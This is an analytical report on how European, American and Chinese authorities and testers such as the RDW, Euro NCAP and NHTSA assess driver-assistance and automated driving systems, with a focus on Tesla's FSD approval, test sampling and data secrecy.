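
| Figure | Published by | What it covers |
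|---|---|---|
| More than 3,000 hours | RDW | The RDW's own testing on tracks and public roads |
| More than 1,000 test runs | RDW | The RDW's own tests under European rules |
| 1.8 million km | RDW | Driving in Europe with FSD Supervised |
| More than 1.6 million km | Electrek | Driving on EU roads |
| More than 13,000 ride-alongs | Electrek | Rides with customers |
| More than 4,500 track scenarios | Electrek | Track tests, without details of who ran them |

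None of Electrek's three figures appears in the RDW's statements. The difference between 1.6 and 1.8 million kilometres may only mean that the RDW also counted later driving. The customer ride-alongs are weak evidence in any case, because they can expose obvious mistakes but are not controlled tests.

The RDW reports 3,000 hours of driving and 1.8 million kilometres. These figures should be kept separate, because 3,000 hours at an average of 60 km/h would cover 180,000 kilometres, a tenth of the reported distance. Tesla's test cars almost certainly drove most of the 1.8 million kilometres. The RDW says it checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, validated the process for collecting them, and had its own data experts review Tesla's statistical analysis.

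The RDW's central comparison was between test cars with FSD Supervised and recent Teslas without it. This was sensible because it avoids comparing a new Tesla with a much older car of another make. But the two groups of cars may have had different kinds of drivers. In Finland, for example, Tesla's test permits covered the company's own drivers, who are trained to expect mistakes and probably take over sooner than a customer would after months of commuting without problems. The RDW has not published which outcomes it compared, how many crashes or near misses there were, or whether both groups of cars drove on similar roads.

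The RDW's statements also do not mention any examination of source code, weights or training data. Its experts must have seen some data from the cars, but the RDW does not specify whether they had complete logs or summaries that Tesla had prepared. Article 25 of the EU's type-approval law would have allowed the RDW to demand the software and algorithms it needed, but nothing it has published indicates that it did. The RDW describes black-box testing, combined with documents and an unknown amount of data from inside the cars.

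### How safe is "at least as safe"?

In April, the RDW called FSD Supervised "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it called the system "at least as safe as" the others. The later wording is closer to the legal test in Article 39, which requires only equivalent safety. The RDW published no data to support either claim.

Both times, its reason was that the car monitors its driver continuously and strictly. The driver's attention is central to the system's safety, and Traficom calls monitoring and intervention by the driver the system's primary means of managing risk. But the introduction to Regulation 171 warns that drivers tend to supervise a system less when it performs better, and that current monitoring can detect physical signs of inattention but not a wandering mind. An authority's test drivers can check whether a warning sounds when they look away, but they can't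 easily show how attentive an ordinary owner will be after six months.

Experience after approval could help answer this. The RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and in June it stated that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "any relevant incidents", a term it did not define. EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* gives Tesla's own count as 23.6 million kilometres up to 5 June, with no collisions on motorways and three crashes on smaller roads. The two accounts are compatible if the RDW counted only serious crashes. EVXL also quotes the Dutch transport minister as citing 24 million miles, probably a unit error.

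Even without a serious crash, this distance is little evidence about the risk of death. At an average of 50 km/h, 24 million kilometres take 480,000 hours. The European Commission suggests a rate of one death per ten million hours for fully automated vehicles. At that rate, about 0.05 deaths would be expected in that time. A system ten times as dangerous would probably also have had no deaths. These kilometres also reflect the combined performance of the software and the people supervising it, so they do not show how often drivers corrected the software's mistakes.

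### The campaigners' questions

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group in Brussels, sent the RDW nine questions. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks for evidence that the system improves safety beyond what mandatory features such as automatic emergency braking already achieve. It also asks how well the car detects a driver who is holding a phone, whether the RDW tested at night and in other countries, how it assessed drivers' overreliance on the system over weeks and months, and whether it considered US investigations into the American version.

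In its June explanation, the RDW answered the question about monitoring after sale. It mentioned extreme weather, busy cities and driving in Europe, but did not specify night-time tests or list the countries. It also gave no measurements of drivers' reaction times and did not describe how it assessed overreliance. In April, the RDW had noted that the European and American versions of the software are not directly comparable. This is a fair reason to be cautious about applying American findings to European cars, but it does not show whether the European version has the same faults.

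ETSC also objected to the EU procedure. Representatives of the member states decide in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, which meets in private. In a letter of 30 April, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), ETSC argued that the vote amounted to a major policy decision because Article 40 would change the rules for everyone. It asked the European Commission to hold public discussions and delay the vote until they produced a consensus. Requiring consensus would let any determined opponent block the system and isn't necessary for transparency, but the case for public discussion doesn't depend on that requirement.

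On 12 June, ETSC wrote to the transport ministers of nearly all the member states that had not yet accepted the Dutch approval, urging them to obtain evidence about the system's safety before deciding (*Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"*, 2026).

### The American statistics

Three days later, Kirkham and Mannes reported for Reuters that Tesla had given regulators misleading figures (*Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators*). They had obtained Tesla's correspondence with regulators through public records requests. In November 2024, Tesla had sent the RDW a link to its safety report, claiming that greater use of FSD makes roads safer. In a presentation sent to Swedish regulators after the Dutch approval, a Tesla manager claimed that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and that the system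 could have saved 32,000 lives.

The comparison had at least two serious flaws. Tesla counted its own cars' crashes only when an airbag deployed, but compared them with an American rate that included much milder crashes. If both groups crashed equally often and airbags deployed in one crash out of five, this method would make the Teslas look five times as safe. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks many newer safety features. The claim about lives saved assumed that Teslas using FSD would replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles.

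The RDW replied that it does not rely on "marketing claims or external statistics" and carries out its own tests and analyses. Vincent Karremans, the Dutch transport minister, told parliament on 16 June that Tesla's figures were open to question but had not been the basis for the approval. According to EVXL, the RDW also said it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla. But in its own June explanation, the RDW confirmed that it used Tesla's data after checking them. The most likely explanation is that the RDW set aside the American statistics and used European data that Tesla had collected.

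The Norwegian road authority reviewed data from the RDW's assessment and found that they differed from those on Tesla's website, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*, published in August. The authority also told drivers that the website makes the cars look safer than they do in the data that European regulators are reviewing. This suggests that the RDW did not simply adopt Tesla's published claims, but it does not show whether the data in its assessment justified approval.

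The correspondence also shows that in April 2025 a Tesla employee asked the RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document. The employee wrote that the company could not provide more information until this was settled. The RDW answered that manufacturers can always ask for an exemption from disclosure. It told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and had not withheld anything at Tesla's request. But it did not explain how details of its tests, or its conclusions about the car's performance, could reveal trade secrets.

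### What other countries could see

Other authorities are entitled to more information than the public. Under Article 39, the RDW must send the European Commission and the other member states a file with the reasons for the exemption, the safety measures, and the test descriptions and results. Reuters could establish only that other regulators were receiving some of the testing information. Regulators in six European countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, declined to release data on the system's tests or performance, also citing trade secrets.

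A country can accept the provisional approval by informing the RDW in writing. Popa reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026) that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had done so by mid-September without running their own tests. Any mistake the RDW had made would therefore have carried over to all five countries.

Finland took longer, and in June Traficom was still reviewing the approval documents with Tesla and the RDW. It published its concerns. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to grasp it while it may be turning, and in time to respond when the car makes a sudden mistake on a slippery road. The cameras may not see far enough to overtake safely on a road with bends and hills. Drivers could also set the system to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 per cent, although not to go beyond 120 km/h on Finnish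 motorways. The justification was that the system sometimes misreads the limit and would otherwise drive too slowly. Traficom accepted that this gives drivers useful flexibility but pointed out that it also lets them speed deliberately.

Traficom nevertheless viewed the system positively overall, and had seen the car often make safer decisions than a human driver. The Finnish review shows that a second authority can ask detailed questions if it has the documents and is willing to wait. But Traficom did not publish the test results behind its judgement, so people outside government couldn't check its reasoning.

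In a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration proposed voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla disabled the function that lets the car exceed speed limits, according to APA's *Schweden zweifelt an Teslas Fahrerassistenzsystem FSD* (2026). An official at the Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body, told Reuters that the agency looks "beyond headline figures", but it did not disclose what other evidence Tesla had given it.

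### A new name and a delayed vote

In the autumn, Tesla changed both the product and its name, and the RDW approved the changes. The new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, appears on the car's display and in the manual. The old name had been awkward for the RDW, which was telling drivers that the car was not self-driving. Regulation 171 also advises manufacturers not to use marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading.

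According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026), Tesla also reduced the amount by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50 to 10 per cent, and the setting now returns to zero whenever the car starts. Drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and the car warns inattentive drivers sooner. These changes address some of the national authorities' objections, but allowing a 10 per cent excess still doesn't meet the Swedish Transport Administration's demands.

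Finland recognised the approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). Traficom said this did not commit Finland to supporting the system in the EU vote, BriefTea's *Tesla driver-assist system now legal in Finland* reports. At that point, eleven EU countries with just over 15 per cent of the EU's population allowed the system, according to Loupia's *Tesla obtient un feu vert temporaire en Finlande* (2026). Italy has since joined them.

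The EU committee had not voted by early December. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee had discussed the case at two meetings and that the agenda for 15 December is the first to list a possible vote. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. Germany's transport minister has backed a quick approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*), but France's minister said in July that France would not accept the system as it then was. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, but Jakobi cites a letter in which the European Commission wrote that all parties still consider further technical changes necessary.

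If the Commission refuses authorisation, the provisional approval ends six months later. Cars built under it before then may still go on sale in the countries that accepted it.

### Who can check the RDW?

Other authorities had some success in checking the RDW's work. They could study its file, question Tesla and withhold recognition, and the system became more restrictive while they were considering whether to recognize the approval. But the best-documented changes were to the system's name, its speed settings and when drivers must hold the wheel, which an outsider can find in the manual or observe in the car. There is no comparable public evidence that another authority re-examined the RDW's statistics or looked inside the network.

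Campaigners and journalists had far less evidence to examine. Public records requests produced letters about the evidence but not the test results. An outsider can confirm that the RDW did substantial testing, but not that the tests were hard enough or that the results supported the decision. This does not mean that the RDW did poor work, only that a careful assessment and a careless one could have produced the same public statements.

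The strongest reason for secrecy is that manufacturers may share more if they trust the authority to keep their documents confidential. Tesla refused to send more information until the RDW had clarified the matter, which shows that this concern is real. But the RDW could have refused approval until it had the documents, and Tesla badly wanted to sell the system in Europe. Some results would also reveal little about the design, such as how many test runs the car failed, at what speeds, and how uncertain the comparison with other Teslas was. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds who has helped develop European rules on automated driving, told Reuters that he saw no reason to keep details of the tests and the car's performance secret.

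Tesla's regular reports would be easy for the RDW to publish first. Regulation 171 requires them to include the distance driven with the system active, the number of serious crashes, how often the car had to respond to an unresponsive driver, how often the system switched itself off, and how much of the distance drivers covered with the speed set above the detected limit. These are fleet-wide totals and contain no code or design documents. If the RDW published them each month, outsiders could at least check its claim that there had been no relevant incidents.

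## What can Euro NCAP and other outside testers establish from a finished car?

The RDW can refuse to approve a car but has kept its test results secret. Euro NCAP can't refuse approval, but it publishes its test methods and ratings. The rating is voluntary, as ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) notes.

Since January 2026, the star rating has depended on safe driving, crash avoidance, protection in a crash and rescue afterwards. The driving software matters most for the first two. Crash avoidance covers automatic emergency braking and systems that stop a car from drifting out of its lane. Euro NCAP grades assisted driving, its term for driver assistance systems, separately from the stars.

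### How a car reaches the test track

Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) allows manufacturers, Euro NCAP's members and third parties to nominate any model on sale or about to go on sale in Europe. Whoever nominates a model pays for the tests. Because others can nominate its cars, a manufacturer can't avoid a rating by declining to take part. If it withholds data on a car that a member has nominated, the car scores nothing for the part of the assessment that requires the data.

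Ideally, the test cars come from a dealer, a distribution centre or the production line. But manufacturers want a rating in time for the launch, when dealers may not have any cars yet. Euro NCAP decides how to obtain the cars and requires random selection, so that the manufacturer can't prepare a special one. If the laboratory finds a prototype part, the manufacturer must pay for a retest. Euro NCAP will also take the manufacturer's next two models from a source such as dealers' stock, at least a month after the first customers receive their cars.

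The laboratory also compares the software version on the car's display with the version the manufacturer has declared to be the latest. Euro NCAP publishes the version number, so owners can see whether their car's software has changed since the test. However, the laboratory does not examine the code behind the version number.

The manufacturer's staff may attend the preparations and ask the laboratory to make corrections, but they may not change anything that affects the test. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a representative who interferes gets a warning the first time and has to leave the second time. The manufacturer may ask the laboratory to drive the car for up to 100 kilometres in traffic to calibrate its sensors. If drivers can adjust how early the car warns or brakes, the laboratory uses the middle setting.

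A manufacturer that gets a bad result can sometimes have the test repeated. The original test must have taken place within four months of the first deliveries, and the manufacturer must find the cause, change production and update the cars already on the road. A bad result can therefore lead to safer cars. But Euro NCAP does not publish the result that the retest replaces, so the public may see only the good score.

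### Predictions for a grid of tests

Euro NCAP used to test emergency braking at a few fixed points. For a car following another that suddenly brakes, there were four test cases. There are now 77 combinations of eleven speeds and seven impact positions, according to *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, a 2026 conference paper by Palao, Schram and colleagues. The paper's lead authors work for Euro NCAP. No laboratory could run every combination for every scenario, so the manufacturer predicts the results and the laboratory checks some of them.

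The manufacturer gives each cell of the grid a colour, usually based on how fast the car would still be going when it hit the target. It can derive the colours from simulations or declare them without further evidence, which Euro NCAP calls a "self-claim". The manufacturer must send its predictions to the laboratory before testing begins. Euro NCAP then draws cells at random, in proportion to the predicted colours. It leaves out red cells, where the manufacturer has predicted a result too poor to earn points.

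Some test cases are too dangerous for the track or too fast for the platforms that carry the dummies, including all car-to-car head-on collisions and crossings where the other vehicle travels faster than 60 km/h. For these, the manufacturer submits simulations or data from its own track tests, and Euro NCAP randomly chooses which cases the manufacturer must document. Euro NCAP reserves the right to test these cases physically, but if it doesn't, a car can earn points for avoiding head-on collisions without being independently tested on them.

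### One scenario from prediction to score

In the simplest scenario, the car drives towards a stationary vehicle. The grid has eight speeds, from 10 to 80 km/h, and seven impact positions across the width of the car, for a total of 56 cells. Euro NCAP divides them into a Standard Range and an Extended Range of harder combinations. At 60 km/h, the colours have these meanings:

| Colour | Impact speed | Measurement that confirms the prediction | Credit in the Standard Range |
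|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No impact | Below 2 km/h | 1 |
| Yellow | Up to 10 km/h | Up to 12 km/h | 0.75 |
| Orange | 10 to 20 km/h | 8 to 22 km/h | 0.5 |
| Brown | 20 to 30 km/h | 18 to 32 km/h | 0.25 |
| Red | Above 30 km/h | Not checked | 0 |

Suppose the manufacturer predicts green for a central impact at 60 km/h and Euro NCAP draws that cell to check. As the car approaches a soft dummy car, robots hold its speed to within 1 km/h and its path to within 5 centimetres. The prediction stands if the car stops in time. It also stands if the car touches the dummy at 1 km/h, because a tolerance of 2 km/h allows for differences between laboratories. If the car hits the dummy at 6 km/h, the true colour is yellow and the check fails. The manufacturer can then pay for two more runs, and the check passes if both succeed.

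The scenario is worth 1.5 points, of which 1.2 are for the Standard Range. If the manufacturer predicts green for 80 per cent of the Standard Range cells and yellow for the rest, the average credit is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95, which gives 1.14 points. The Extended Range is worth 0.15 points, and every colour except red earns the same credit there. Euro NCAP rounds the result down in steps, so a car with 60 per cent of these cells better than red gets half the points, or 0.075. The last 0.15 points are for robustness, meaning the car still performs well when conditions vary. Eight kinds of variation apply in this scenario, and a manufacturer that successfully claims four of them gets 0.075 points, which brings the scenario's total to 1.29.

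Euro NCAP checks three cells in the Standard Range and two in the Extended Range. If all the checks succeed, the predicted score stands. If one Standard Range check fails, the car keeps two-thirds of the 1.14 points, or 0.76. If two fail, a manufacturer that relied on self-claims gets nothing for the Standard Range, while one whose simulations Euro NCAP has accepted keeps a third.

### How many wrong predictions would the checks find?

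If 5 per cent of a manufacturer's declared results are wrong and a tester checks 20 of them at random, the tester has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong result (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Euro NCAP takes a larger sample but divides it among many scenarios. Its frontal-collision protocol provides for up to 129 track checks, 79 of them in the Standard Range. If 5 per cent of the manufacturer's predictions were wrong throughout, the laboratory would almost certainly find at least one error. However, most scenarios have only three checks in the Standard Range, so the chance of finding an error in any one of those scenarios is only 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). The laboratory would therefore discover that the manufacturer makes mistakes, but most of the mistakes would remain in the score. Sampling each scenario separately does mean that a very bad one is likely to be found even if the others are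 good. If half the predictions for a scenario were wrong, the laboratory would have an 88 per cent chance of finding an error in three checks.

The checks also affect what a manufacturer gains by exaggerating. Suppose that it would honestly have to mark a share w of the cells red and the rest green. An honest prediction earns 1 − w of the available points. If the manufacturer instead declares every cell green, it keeps all the points when three checks succeed and two-thirds when two succeed. Its expected share is:

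(1 − w)³ + ⅔ × 3w(1 − w)² = (1 − w)(1 − w²)

This is always less than 1 − w, but often not by much. If a fifth of the cells should be red, an honest manufacturer gets 80 per cent of the points and one that exaggerates gets 77 per cent on average. Exaggerating loses many more points if those cells should be yellow, because an honest manufacturer would then get 95 per cent.

For predictions from accepted simulations, the penalty is proportional to the share of failed checks. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that declares red cells green can expect exactly 1 − w, so it loses nothing on average. Euro NCAP has to rely on its separate checks of the simulations to deter exaggeration.

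These calculations assume that the car always fails where the prediction is wrong. A car that succeeds in half its runs at a given point has a 62.5 per cent chance of passing the check, because it may succeed at the first attempt (0.5) or fail and then succeed twice (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The extra runs protect manufacturers from an unlucky result, but they also make unreliable braking harder to detect.

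### What the simulations leave out

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) requires a manufacturer that uses simulation to submit a dossier on the simulator, the vehicle model and the sensors, and to compare simulated runs with its own track tests. After the manufacturer submits its predictions, Euro NCAP draws the cells to be tested. The manufacturer then uploads the simulated data for those cells, and the laboratory drives the same tests on the track.

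When approaching a vehicle ahead, the simulated and real cars should start to brake within 0.2 seconds of each other, and any impact speeds should differ by no more than 1 metre per second (3.6 km/h). Euro NCAP also compares the shapes of the two deceleration curves. These limits are provisional. At least 75 per cent of the checks in a group of scenarios must meet the criteria. If fewer do, the manufacturer can revise its simulation. If the results still do not match, Euro NCAP applies its stricter scoring for self-claims to the whole group.

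This procedure tests how accurately the simulator predicts braking, but not how reliably the car detects objects. Euro NCAP lets the manufacturer assume "perfect perception", so every object in a sensor's field of view appears in the simulation as soon as the real sensors would normally have classified it. Such a simulator would always detect the white trailer that a camera network misses against a bright sky. Euro NCAP also receives only the dossier and the data, not a working copy of the simulator, so it can't search for failures itself.

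### Changing the conditions

Emergency braking tests take place on a dry track with a plain background, without rain or strong shadows, and never towards direct sunlight. These rules make results comparable between laboratories, but real crashes often happen in worse conditions.

To address this, Euro NCAP has added test variations that it calls robustness layers. Five of them concern the car's decisions and control. In four of these, the target moves slightly faster or slower, brakes at a different rate, starts from another position or faces another direction. In the fifth, a human driver replaces the robots that steer and control speed. Euro NCAP suggests that the driver look at a phone or the car's screen to avoid reacting to the target unintentionally.

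Euro NCAP draws one of these layers at random for each scenario and applies it to the checks in the Standard Range. In the stationary vehicle scenario, for example, the laboratory might turn the dummy car by 20 degrees. If the car being tested then does worse than predicted, the layer fails, and the laboratory repeats the test with the dummy straight and continues without the layer. The manufacturer loses the credit for that layer, which in this scenario is 0.15 ÷ 8, or less than 0.02 points. If the same layer fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, the manufacturer loses the credit for it in every scenario with that kind of road user.

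The other eight layers concern perception, and for most of them the manufacturer supplies evidence from real-world driving. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) asks the manufacturer to describe its sensors, methods and dataset and to show that the car can classify the objects. Euro NCAP may request track tests for darkness, glare from headlamps, a cluttered background and obstructed views. Its protocol provides no such tests for bad weather, low sun, unusual colours or shapes, or other types of vehicle, such as lorries. The white trailer would combine three of the conditions without track tests, so Euro NCAP would depend on the manufacturer's evidence in a case where an independent test would be most useful.

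In early research, Palao and colleagues tested four cars on variations of a basic scenario. Most cars coped with moderate changes in speed and impact position until they had much less time to react. Changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position caused problems more often than changes to the scene. But some cars that scored well in the basic test braked much less when there were traffic cones beside the road, a parked vehicle or a partly hidden pedestrian. The researchers also tried speed bumps, a high-visibility jacket and two pedestrians walking together. Four cars are too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are, and the published results are qualitative, but they show that passing the basic test is weak evidence that a car will cope with a slightly different one.

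These weaknesses count for little in the rating. About 80 per cent of the points for frontal and lane-departure collisions are for the Standard Range, 10 per cent for the Extended Range and 10 per cent for robustness. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car with limited robustness can still get a moderate to good rating, and that the programme "is not fully independent" where it relies on manufacturers' evidence. They call this reliance transitional and expect robustness to count for more in future.

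They also argue that consumers gain little from knowing whether perception or planning caused a failure. This is reasonable for a rating, because a buyer needs to know whether the car brakes. But an engineer who has to fix the fault needs to know the cause, as does an authority that wants to know where else it might occur.

A car that brakes hard for shadows would still do very well in tests where braking is always right. Euro NCAP therefore requires a dossier on false alarms when emergency braking cuts the car's speed by more than 35 km/h in tests at 40 km/h or above. It may also add tests in which the car should not brake.

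### Assisted driving and public roads

Testers check cruise control differently. The manufacturer predicts at which speeds the car can avoid a collision by braking more gently than in an emergency. For several scenarios, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) has the laboratory test the highest speed predicted as green, the highest predicted as orange and one speed chosen at random. If a result doesn't match the prediction, the laboratory tests neighbouring speeds until it finds one where the prediction holds. If performance gets steadily worse as speed rises, this is more efficient than random checking because it concentrates on the limits of what the car can do. Testers could still miss a fault that appears only at one middling speed.

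The laboratory runs every prescribed cut-in test, but only two use a car as the target, and manufacturers know the settings of both in advance. One has the same speeds and timing as the milder version of the French track test. In the other, the tested car drives at 120 km/h and the dummy at 70 km/h, with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, or a gap of about 21 metres.

The assisted-driving grade also depends on how well the car keeps its driver engaged. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives up to 100 points for the assistance and up to 100 for driver engagement, but counts only the lower score. It then adds up to 100 points for the car's response to emergencies and faults. A car with 90 points for assistance, 60 for engagement and 70 for emergencies and faults gets 130 points and the grade "Moderate". With 90 for engagement, it would get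 160 points and the grade "Very Good". Up to ten of the engagement points depend on the system's name. "Full Self-Driving" would earn none of these, while "Tesla Assisted Driving" would probably earn all ten.

Euro NCAP also gives cars points for detecting distractions, including the phone use that ETSC asked the RDW about. The manufacturer submits a dossier with its predicted score, and the laboratory spot-checks how soon the car detects the distraction and how it responds.

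The laboratory also blocks the sensors one by one, for example by covering a radar with absorbent material. It does this before the car starts, while the car is moving without assistance and while the assistance is active. The system should not start, or should switch itself off, and should warn the driver. The manufacturer must declare the effect of each blockage beforehand. If it claims that the car performs just as well without a sensor, the laboratory covers that sensor and repeats a braking or steering test. This lets Euro NCAP check a claim about the car's design without seeing its internal signals.

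A laboratory drives each car for at least 2,000 kilometres on public roads in three to five European countries, following a route that Euro NCAP chooses. At least 10 per cent of the distance must be driven at night. The drive mainly measures how often the car displays the correct speed limit. To earn the points for distance, the car must display the correct limit for more than 80 per cent of the route.

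### The plan for 2029

Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, wants to go further. Smy reports in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers 'gaming' crash tests with real-world testing* that Euro NCAP plans to define a domain of speeds and configurations and then "test whatever we think is interesting to test" within it. From 2029, test drivers will also assess other assistance systems over long distances on public roads. Palao and colleagues describe a similar change, in which the manufacturer would declare the ranges where its system works and testers would examine many combinations within those ranges, partly by simulation.

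Testing between the grid points would make it harder to tune a car to the test. But if the laboratory tests one car at 47 km/h behind a parked van and another at 62 km/h on an open road, consumers can't directly compare their scores. Choosing test conditions at random across the domain would give a fairer estimate of how often each car fails, while choosing them deliberately would probably find more failures. Euro NCAP could use random tests for the score and deliberate ones to look for weaknesses, though it would then have to decide how many points to deduct for a weakness.

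### Testing without the manufacturer's predictions

In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi worked with the state broadcaster CCTV to test driver assistance systems in 15 dangerous scenarios, six on a closed stretch of motorway and nine representing city traffic. In one motorway scenario, the car ahead changed lanes at the last moment to reveal a stationary vehicle. Others included roadworks at night and an imitation wild boar. None of the 36 cars tested on the motorway passed all six scenarios. Two Teslas did best, passing five each.

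The Huawei-led car alliance HIMA dismissed this as a "so-called test" and declined to comment further. Other critics objected that speeds and distances had not been the same for every car. Such differences matter in the scenario with the hidden vehicle, where an extra second can decide whether the car stops in time. In a similar Euro NCAP test, the car ahead must start its lane change exactly three seconds before it would hit the stationary vehicle.

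The number of runs was also small for a ranking. The motorway tests were widely reported to total 216 runs, so each of the 36 cars apparently attempted each of the six scenarios once. A car with a two-thirds chance of passing each scenario would pass five or six of them 35 per cent of the time, and three or fewer 32 per cent of the time. Two equally good cars could easily end up far apart in the table. But a crash that the car should have avoided is still evidence of a weakness, even if the next car had an easier run, so the test was better for finding failures than for identifying the safest car.

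Testers could combine the two approaches. Euro NCAP's predictions let a laboratory check a large grid with relatively few runs, but they steer it toward conditions that the manufacturer has already considered. A tester like Dongchedi can choose a wild boar without anyone having to agree that it belongs in the protocol. If it then repeated each failed run under controlled conditions, manufacturers would find the results much harder to dismiss.

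### What the law allows independent researchers to do

Anyone who lawfully owns a car can generally test its behaviour on private land and publish the results, subject to the usual rules on safety and defamation. The law is more complicated for a researcher who wants to look inside the car, for example to extract its software or study how its cameras can be deceived.

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, which come up for renewal every three years, and one covers good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, including cars. This exemption does not override other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which restricts unauthorised access to computers. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security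 research under that act, but companies can still sue. A researcher who examines their own car therefore faces much less legal risk than one who enters the manufacturer's servers.

EU law lets the lawful user of a program observe, study and test how it works while running it. Decompilation, which turns the program back into something closer to readable code, is mostly allowed only for narrow purposes such as making other software compatible. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive generally permits people to learn secrets by taking apart a product they lawfully possess, unless a valid contract forbids it. National computer misuse laws also apply, and they differ in how well they protect researchers.

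None of these rules requires a manufacturer to help. A researcher may be free to extract a neural network from a car but still have to work out its format, find a computer that can run it and reconstruct the inputs it takes. The manufacturer could easily supply all of this, but an independent researcher generally has no right to it.

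## What access do regulators have in the United States, Britain and China?

The Dutch RDW could question Tesla for 18 months because Tesla needed its approval. American federal regulators have no such approval power, so they learn most of what they know about a driving system after it is on the road. Britain has passed a law with much stronger powers, but most of them are not yet in force. From July 2027, China will require third-party tests before sale.

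| Authority | When access comes | What compels the company |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Mostly after deployment | Crash-reporting order, duty to answer questions, threat of a recall |
| California | Before testing and deployment, then continuously | Permits that the state can suspend |
| Britain | Before authorisation and afterwards, once the law is fully in force | Authorisation, fines and criminal penalties |
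| China | Before sale and afterwards | Type approval |

### Crash reports in the United States

Under self-certification, a manufacturer can sell cars with a new driving system without first showing it to NHTSA, and no federal standard yet covers how an automated driving system must drive. NHTSA gets information most regularly through its 2021 Standing General Order, which requires 106 named companies to report certain crashes.

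According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the reporting rules cover a crash if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The company has five days to report the crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly, such as those causing more than $1,000 of damage, but they don't have to report such crashes involving driver assistance.

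NHTSA published this notice in March 2026 because it needs permission from the White House budget office to keep collecting the reports. The notice presents these rules as modifications, but companies have followed them since June 2025. Among other changes, the rules no longer require companies to report some minor crashes or to file reports for months without crashes. In May, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* asked the office to reinstate the permission instead of extending it, so the permission had probably lapsed.

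From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADSs and 787 involving driver assistance systems, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By July 2026, NHTSA's contacts with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The order therefore helps alert NHTSA to problems, but the reports contain little about causes. NHTSA estimates that a company needs two hours to prepare a report, including an hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes of a lawyer's. The company describes the crash in its own words and does not have to attach the car's logs.

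A company also only has to report crashes it learns about. When NHTSA closed its main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which airbags or similar devices deployed. Airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of crashes recorded by American police. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why many of Tesla's reports had arrived months after the crashes.

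The public sees less than NHTSA does because companies can ask the agency to keep parts of a report confidential. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further deaths from federal records, but the redactions limit what readers can learn about how they happened.

### What federal investigators have obtained

If NHTSA suspects a defect, it can order a company to answer specific questions and hand over records. A company that refuses risks fines. But NHTSA can force a recall only if it can show that the defect poses an unreasonable risk.

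Federal investigators have obtained internal logs in this way. In the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA used data and video from Tesla's cars to study 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and other vehicles stopped at the roadside. It reported in 2022 that Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact on average, which a roadside witness could not have known. Where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

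American regulators have also obtained source code, though not from an automated driving system. In 2010 and 2011, NASA engineers working for NHTSA analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software while investigating reports of cars accelerating by themselves. They found no electronic fault that could explain dangerous acceleration at high speed. The engineers could read this code because people had written it line by line. NHTSA has not reported examining a driving network's weights in a comparable way, or running a copy of such a network on its own scenarios.

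A recent investigation of Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, began after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, behaviour that anyone could see. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 and said it had installed the correction in all its cars by 17 November. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes continued reports of illegal passing. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the correction worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions.

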